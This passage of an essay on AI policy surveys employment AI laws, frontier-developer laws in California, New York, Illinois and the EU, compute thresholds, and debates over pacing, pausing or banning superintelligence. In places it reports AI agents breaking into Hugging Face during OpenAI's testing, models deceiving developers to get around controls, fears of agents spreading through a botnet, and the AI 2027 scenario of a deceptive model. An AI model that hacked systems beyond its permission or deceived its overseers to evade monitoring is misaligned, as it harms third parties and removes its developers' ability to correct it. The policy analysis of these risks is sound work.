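Connecticut also chose disclosure. Its SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, what kinds of personal data the tool uses, and where the data come from. Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut's Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) notes that the requirement applies only to tools that businesses deploy from October 2027. The employment rules do not require risk assessments or mention "algorithmic discrimination", according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The retailer could therefore comply without comparing how its tool treats men and women.

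SB 5 covers more than hiring. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes it as a set of linked but separate bills. One part regulates AI companions, chatbots that imitate friendship or romance, and could in effect ban companies from providing some chatbots to children. Operators must detect and respond when users talk about harming themselves, and must disclose that the companion is an AI if users could mistake it for a person (Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026)). Since October 2026, employers have also had to state in mass layoff notices whether AI or other new technology contributed, as CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* explains. Lawmakers could use these notices to track how often companies replace workers with AI, though the notices will not prevent layoffs.

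California lawmakers went beyond requiring disclosure, but for fewer kinds of decisions. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, partly because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools, according to HR Dive. The legislature responded in 2026 with SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal and would forbid employers to rely solely on AI for either. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it would be the first such law in the country if enacted (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

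A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it would satisfy a simple ban on AI-only decisions. SB 947 therefore adds duties for employers that rely "primarily" on a tool, including human review, notices and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the bill's final passage, the reviewer must look for other evidence, such as the worker's output, personnel file or witness interviews, and the employer may not use the tool's conclusion if nothing corroborates it. These reviews take time, but they make it much harder to fire someone because of a software error.

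### "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest theoretical defence of regulating uses. They call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and its effects on society will arrive over decades, though they still consider it important enough to compare to electricity and the internet. They expect the effects to be slow because, after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and other organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, and the benefits barely showed in national productivity figures for nearly 40 years.

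Their figures on AI itself are now dated. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If organisations continue to adopt AI slowly in medicine, finance and other sensitive fields, regulators will have time to see which uses cause harm and write rules for them. After the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, when automated trading helped cause a brief plunge in American share prices, regulators added new limits on trading.

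Slow adoption gives little protection against criminals, who do not have to wait for a company to reorganise. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They agreed that the risks of misuse are real but preferred resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

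Resilience against cyberattacks means paying experts to use AI to find weaknesses in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids before criminals do. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful models through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight releases. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it brittle because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government would have to keep widening its restrictions. If most businesses then depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect all of those businesses.

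The delay could still be useful. If a restriction holds attackers back for four months, a bank might fix its software in that time. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old system would be exposed for eight months instead of twelve. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short delays can give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government has underinvested in resilience, which requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier and may be all a government can do, which weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case in practice.

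### Harm before anyone uses the model

Rules on uses can miss harm that begins inside an AI company. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was still testing them, so there was no employer, bank or other customer to regulate.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they kept their framework. They think the loss-of-control incidents were mainly security failures and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how these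 companies organise their safety work, as a way to "pace the frontier".

Liability fits easily with regulating how AI is used, because a developer that runs an agent on a computer with internet access is already using it. Standards for a laboratory's internal organisation are harder to separate from regulating development. Kapoor and Narayanan now support much of what advocates of binding duties on developers want, including transparency and audits. The two sides still disagree mainly about licences and other limits on who may have powerful models.

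They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This is some evidence for gradual change, but these agents were bad at concealing what they did, and later ones may be better. In July, before the full investigation of the Hugging Face attack appeared, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as recursive self-improvement might cause. Someone who expects that break soon has less reason to wait for harmful uses to appear.

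Rules on development can also miss harm that begins after release. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote their own training notes and updated themselves. One small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving more than 70 per cent. If companies sell models that keep learning, a hospital's model could become expert in treatments that kill without leaving a trace. Tests before release would not find abilities the model had not yet learned, and a computing threshold could exempt the model if it were small.

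## The case for binding duties on developers of the most capable models

Some dangers may come from a model itself rather than from any particular use. If training gives a model the ability to help make a biological weapon, every product that runs on the model may carry that ability, and a rule for employers or hospitals will not remove it. Advocates of binding duties on frontier developers so want the law to apply where the ability first appears. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few to watch.

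Advocates also argue that competition gives companies a reason to test less than they would like. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a law that makes all of them run the same tests reduces that risk. Some developers agree, and Amodei has called for mandatory testing. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law on frontier developers in July 2026, he said the alternative was to let a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

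The case for these duties is weaker if dangerous abilities spread quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so duties on a few companies would soon leave out many models with the same abilities. Advocates can reply that there is the most uncertainty about the newest models, and that a few months' warning is useful.

Advocates disagree about how much power governments need. The mildest proposals make developers publish their safety plans, and the strongest let a government block a model. These are the main laws so far:

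| Law | Developers it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | California's main duties, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
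| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | California's main duties, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy; for the largest models, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

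### Disclosure

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, proposed yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a regulatory board, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The weaker law he signed in September 2025 follows their report and takes what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "very light-touch approach".

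The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside testers. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

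SB 53 makes a company's voluntary commitments binding but lets the company choose them. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject and comply with whatever it publishes. The law does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or which precautions are good enough, and in principle a company could write that it seldom uses outside testers.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, but they must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days. The law also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a violation or a specific danger to the authorities.

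An early dispute showed that vague promises are hard to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the requirement to cover only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53, had announced none by early December 2026.

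New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced most of the act's text with language from California's law.

The differences that remain are small but could matter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its main owners and contacts. This resembles a licence, but the company has to supply information and pay a share of the regulator's costs, not prove that its model is safe.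 The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it may be able to make some duties more precise without waiting for the legislature.

### Incident reporting

A published framework describes what a company plans to do, while an incident report tells the government what went wrong. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

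- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The laws set the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

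The definition leaves out some events that a government would want to know about, such as the theft of a model's weights by a foreign spy agency that has not yet used them to hurt anyone.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so the attack would most likely qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. But the laws exclude deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so this exclusion might not apply. Lawyers could argue either side, which would give a company an excuse not to report such an incident.

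California gives developers 15 days to send reports to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. Confidentiality makes honest reporting less damaging to the company and keeps security flaws from attackers, though it also prevents outside researchers from learning much from any one failure.

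The penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three state laws mention only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models, hide an incident and face no fine under these clauses.

### Outside audits

When a law requires only disclosure and incident reports, the government largely depends on what the company says about itself. Illinois is the first state to require a check by someone outside the company. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move beyond transparency, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the rest of the law generally follows those of California and New York.

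The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor needs experience with experts on frontier-model safety and may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read those documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit risks the same penalties as one that breaks its own framework.

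The auditor judges compliance rather than safety. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model's knowledge of biological weapons with 50 easy questions. The auditor must check that the company ran the test and examine its internal controls, but need not decide whether the test could detect a dangerous model. The licensed verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act would have to make that judgment.

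The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either one to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Even so, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing had the same problem. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for auditing. Congress responded by restricting such work and creating a board to inspect auditors of public companies.

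California has started with AI auditors rather than developers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state sets requirements for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. These organisations need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. In its analysis of an earlier draft, an Assembly committee called them "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

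Neither law requires frontier developers to hire auditors, but both could help supply the competent auditors that an audit requirement depends on. Illinois has set a 2028 deadline in the hope that the profession will be ready by then. California is helping to build the profession but has not yet required frontier developers to use it.

### The EU's duties and its power to withdraw a model

The EU regulates many more models than the American states do. Its duties apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish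 a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model falls into the highest category.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

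These duties go further than SB 53 because the Act requires a provider to reduce the risk as well as describe its approach. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* similarly contrasts Europe's obligations to govern risk with California's published framework. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, shows companies one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties by other means.

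Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can enforce the duties by demanding documents and testing a model itself. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. No fine or withdrawal under these rules had become public by early December 2026.

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than the American ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.01 per cent of its revenue, and up to $300 million in the EU, which is 3 per cent. A company guided only by its finances might accept California's fine to avoid a month's delay, although it would also have to consider the publicity.

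### How a computing threshold works

All these laws use the amount of computing in training to decide which models to cover. Developers can estimate it with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a neural network on each token. The network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

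Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20 per cent above the American threshold and 12 times the European threshold for systemic risk.

Only active parameters count in this formula. Many large models consist of separate parts and activate just a few of them for each token. If the model had 10^12 parameters in total but used only a tenth of them at a time, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold but still above the European one.

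A computing threshold is useful because a developer can calculate how much computing a model will need before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It also spares small companies, which can't afford that much computing. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. New York's original bill set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs as well as 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

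### What the threshold misses

Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer could match the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations using 6 × 10^25 after eight months and 1.5 × 10^25 after two years. The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold because they keep training larger models, but the developers behind them could later reach the same dangerous abilities while staying below it, where the duties don't apply.

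California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and need further legislation. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The threshold also ignores computing that a company spends when it runs a finished model. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a company lets a model write 100 times as many tokens while it works on a problem, it spends roughly 100 times as much computing on the answer and often gets a better one. The model may then do things that it could not do when the company first tested it, yet its training total does not change. (Further training does count, including reinforcement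 learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.)

The laws cover a model less fully when a company only uses it internally than when it sells it. In California, New York and Illinois, a company must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others. Before that, a large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. In California the summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the company notifies the state. In New York and Illinois, a state agency must agree to such a change. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months to build its successor before the public learned that the first one existed.

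### Whether developers should need approval

Some advocates think companies should need government approval before releasing the most dangerous models, or even before training them. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed licences as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

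Supporters of binding duties base their case on harm that nobody can undo. A fine comes too late if criminals have already used a model to start an epidemic, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Supporters have a precedent in medicine, where American law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

Under an approval requirement, a developer needs evidence that a model is safe before proceeding, whereas a regulator with an emergency power to stop a model needs evidence of danger to intervene. Uncertain evidence therefore leads to delay under an approval requirement but release under an emergency power. Evidence about new models is often uncertain, so the choice between the two could decide many cases.

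No American state has gone that far. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closest. It required developers to test for an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model that posed one, but it left the decision to the developer, and the final law dropped the ban. The idea of government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models has gained some support in business. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called for such authority in November 2026.

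Critics expect the largest developers to capture the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI licensing agency would be vulnerable because it would need technical experts whom the companies employ or might later hire. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models would concentrate power among those allowed to have them.

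Supporters reply that companies already have great influence because they write their own frameworks and choose their own auditors. An agency can publish its reasons, pay salaries that compete with industry, limit how soon its staff may join a company it regulates, and answer to a court. These measures reduce the risk of regulatory capture but don't remove it. Capture remains a stronger objection to licensing than to disclosure, because a captured agency can deny a license to keep a rival off the market, whereas anyone can judge a published report.

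Licences might keep out rivals even if the agency is honest. The application fee would matter little, since a $5 million review adds less than 4 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run. Delay would hurt more, because during a six-month review an established company could keep selling its older, approved models while a new company earned nothing. Lawmakers could set a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but then an overworked agency would approve models it had not examined.

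Much depends on how accurate the tests are and how much harm a dangerous model could do. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also fails 5 per cent of safe ones. The agency would block nine of the 10 dangerous models, along with about 50 safe ones. If a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, blocking nine of them may be worth delaying 50 safe ones. If most of the dangerous models would only make some crimes slightly easier, the agency would do more harm than good.

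## The case for slowing or stopping capability work

The laws on frontier developers mostly let companies make their models more capable as fast as they can, provided they publish, test and report what the law requires. Some researchers, politicians and heads of AI companies want to slow this down. Others want to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. People often treat these as the same demand in public debate, but the two restrictions would end under different conditions.

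| Demand | What it restrains | Who makes it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pacing | How fast leading companies increase capability | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Sam Altman of OpenAI | No fixed end; companies advance as safety work catches up |
| Conditional pause | Work beyond a given level of capability | PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023 | Evidence that the next step is safe |
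| Prohibition | Superintelligence | Signatories of a 2025 statement; MIRI; two members of Congress | Scientific consensus and public support, or only repeal |

The same person can make more than one of these demands. Amodei rejects a pause, but he wants the law to stop companies from training models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A company that reached a threshold before then would have to pause.

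### The argument and who denies it

A more capable model can do more harm if it misbehaves or a criminal misuses it. Preventing that harm depends on safety knowledge, which researchers build by studying models and correcting mistakes. If capability grows faster than this knowledge, each new model is harder to control than the last.

Suppose that controlling the newest model requires 20 more units of knowledge each year but researchers gain only 10, so the shortfall grows by 10 a year. Halving the pace of capability work would stop that growth but leave the existing shortfall in place. People who think today's shortfall is tolerable can therefore support slowing it, while those who think the shortfall is already dangerous have a reason to want a pause in capability work.

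Opponents reject different steps of the argument:

| Premise | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Very capable AI could cause a catastrophe | Donald Trump, who has called such fears a hoax |
| Preventing one takes knowledge that developers lack | Kapoor and Narayanan, who blame recent incidents mainly on poor security |
| Capability is growing faster than that knowledge | People who expect gradual change, again including Kapoor and Narayanan |
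| Slower capability work would let safety research catch up | Amodei, about the models of 2023 |
| The companies and countries that matter can hold back together | Mike Johnson, who expects China to pull ahead |
| The extra safety is worth the delay | Marc Andreessen, who expects any delay to cost lives |

Some evidence suggests that capability work is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate does not measure how fast safety knowledge is growing.

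Amodei's change of mind concerns the fourth premise. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

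This reasoning also creates a difficulty for Amodei. If safety researchers in 2023 needed stronger models to learn anything useful, researchers today may need stronger models than they have, and pacing would delay those too. He answers that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is plausible for faults that already appear in current models, but less so for faults that only a more capable model would have.

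### The July letter and Amodei's first plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would accelerate progress. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

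Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They also described "intense competitive pressure" against any company slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which other people also use to describe the United States and China.

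Altman gave a different reason for slowing down. He said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He meant defences outside the AI companies, similar to the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan favour. Extra time could help people build these defences even if researchers learned nothing new about controlling models.

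In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He also worried that, within six to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not calculate the probability of this.

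Dario Amodei's plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (understanding what happens inside them) and testing, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

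ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the most feasible international agreement was a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected joint testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. But research inside an AI company is much harder to observe than missile silos, which satellites could count.

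### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and regulators could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This power is broader than the FRONTIER Act's, which is limited to imminent catastrophic risks. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a floor and AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

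The speed limit would require a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before using it to build the next one.

A fixed wait between model generations has more effect as development speeds up. If a model took 180 days to build its successor, a 14-day wait would add less than 8 per cent to the time between models. If it took 30 days, a company could produce 12 generations in a year without a wait, about eight with a 14-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

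Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version and exempted safety work. The exemption is sensible but hard to enforce, because the same research can improve both safety and capabilities, as OpenAI's work on following instructions did in 2022. An evaluator inside the company would have to judge whether a project that made a model better at following instructions also made it more capable.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft, and it moved staff to this work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO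 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A six-week delay would matter if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

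Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed that companies limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

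Their reason for the limit would still apply if alignment were solved. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that society, as well as AI companies, should decide how far the technology may exceed people (Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026)).

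To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct tokens probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own results over time. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better.

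Pachocki has admitted that companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If two models give the same text the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, a perplexity of 10 for the first corresponds to about 6.3 for the second, although neither predicts the text better. A common test could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens. Pachocki also conceded that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which would be harder to correct. Computing thresholds have a similar limitation.

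Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people, though they were much worse at most other tasks. A limit set relative to human intelligence would therefore depend heavily on the other tests, which OpenAI has specified less fully.

The essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts the essay's reliance on agreement among AI companies with Amodei's reliance on law. OpenAI had earlier proposed a larger role for governments. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by an international agency that could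 inspect developers.

### Pauses and prohibitions

PauseAI wants to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Altman came close to calling for a conditional pause when he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train systems without a strong case that people would keep control of them (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). It is difficult to agree on what counts as a strong case and who decides.

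The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described what such a pause might look like in its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In one ending, the leading American company discovers that its best model is deceiving it. The company shuts the model down, returns to an older one and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. In the other ending, the company keeps racing and humanity dies. The group presented the slowdown as a guess about how people might muddle through, not as a recommendation.

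In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed it. This ban would also be conditional, but no single company could end it by passing a test.

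Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban. Casar wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That wording is a problem because a developer might learn that a system is uncontrollable only after building it.

MIRI avoids this problem by setting the limit much lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold for frontier models. Governments would also track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing models, but the limit would block many new ones that would probably be harmless.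 MIRI accepts this because it thinks that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that a single failure could kill everyone.

Amodei disagrees on that point, since he believes companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: the benefits of AI, his confidence that it can be built safely, and the danger that authoritarian states build it first. Universal participation would remove only the last, so his answer would show whether the other two are enough for him to oppose a pause.

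### Whether the companies are serving themselves

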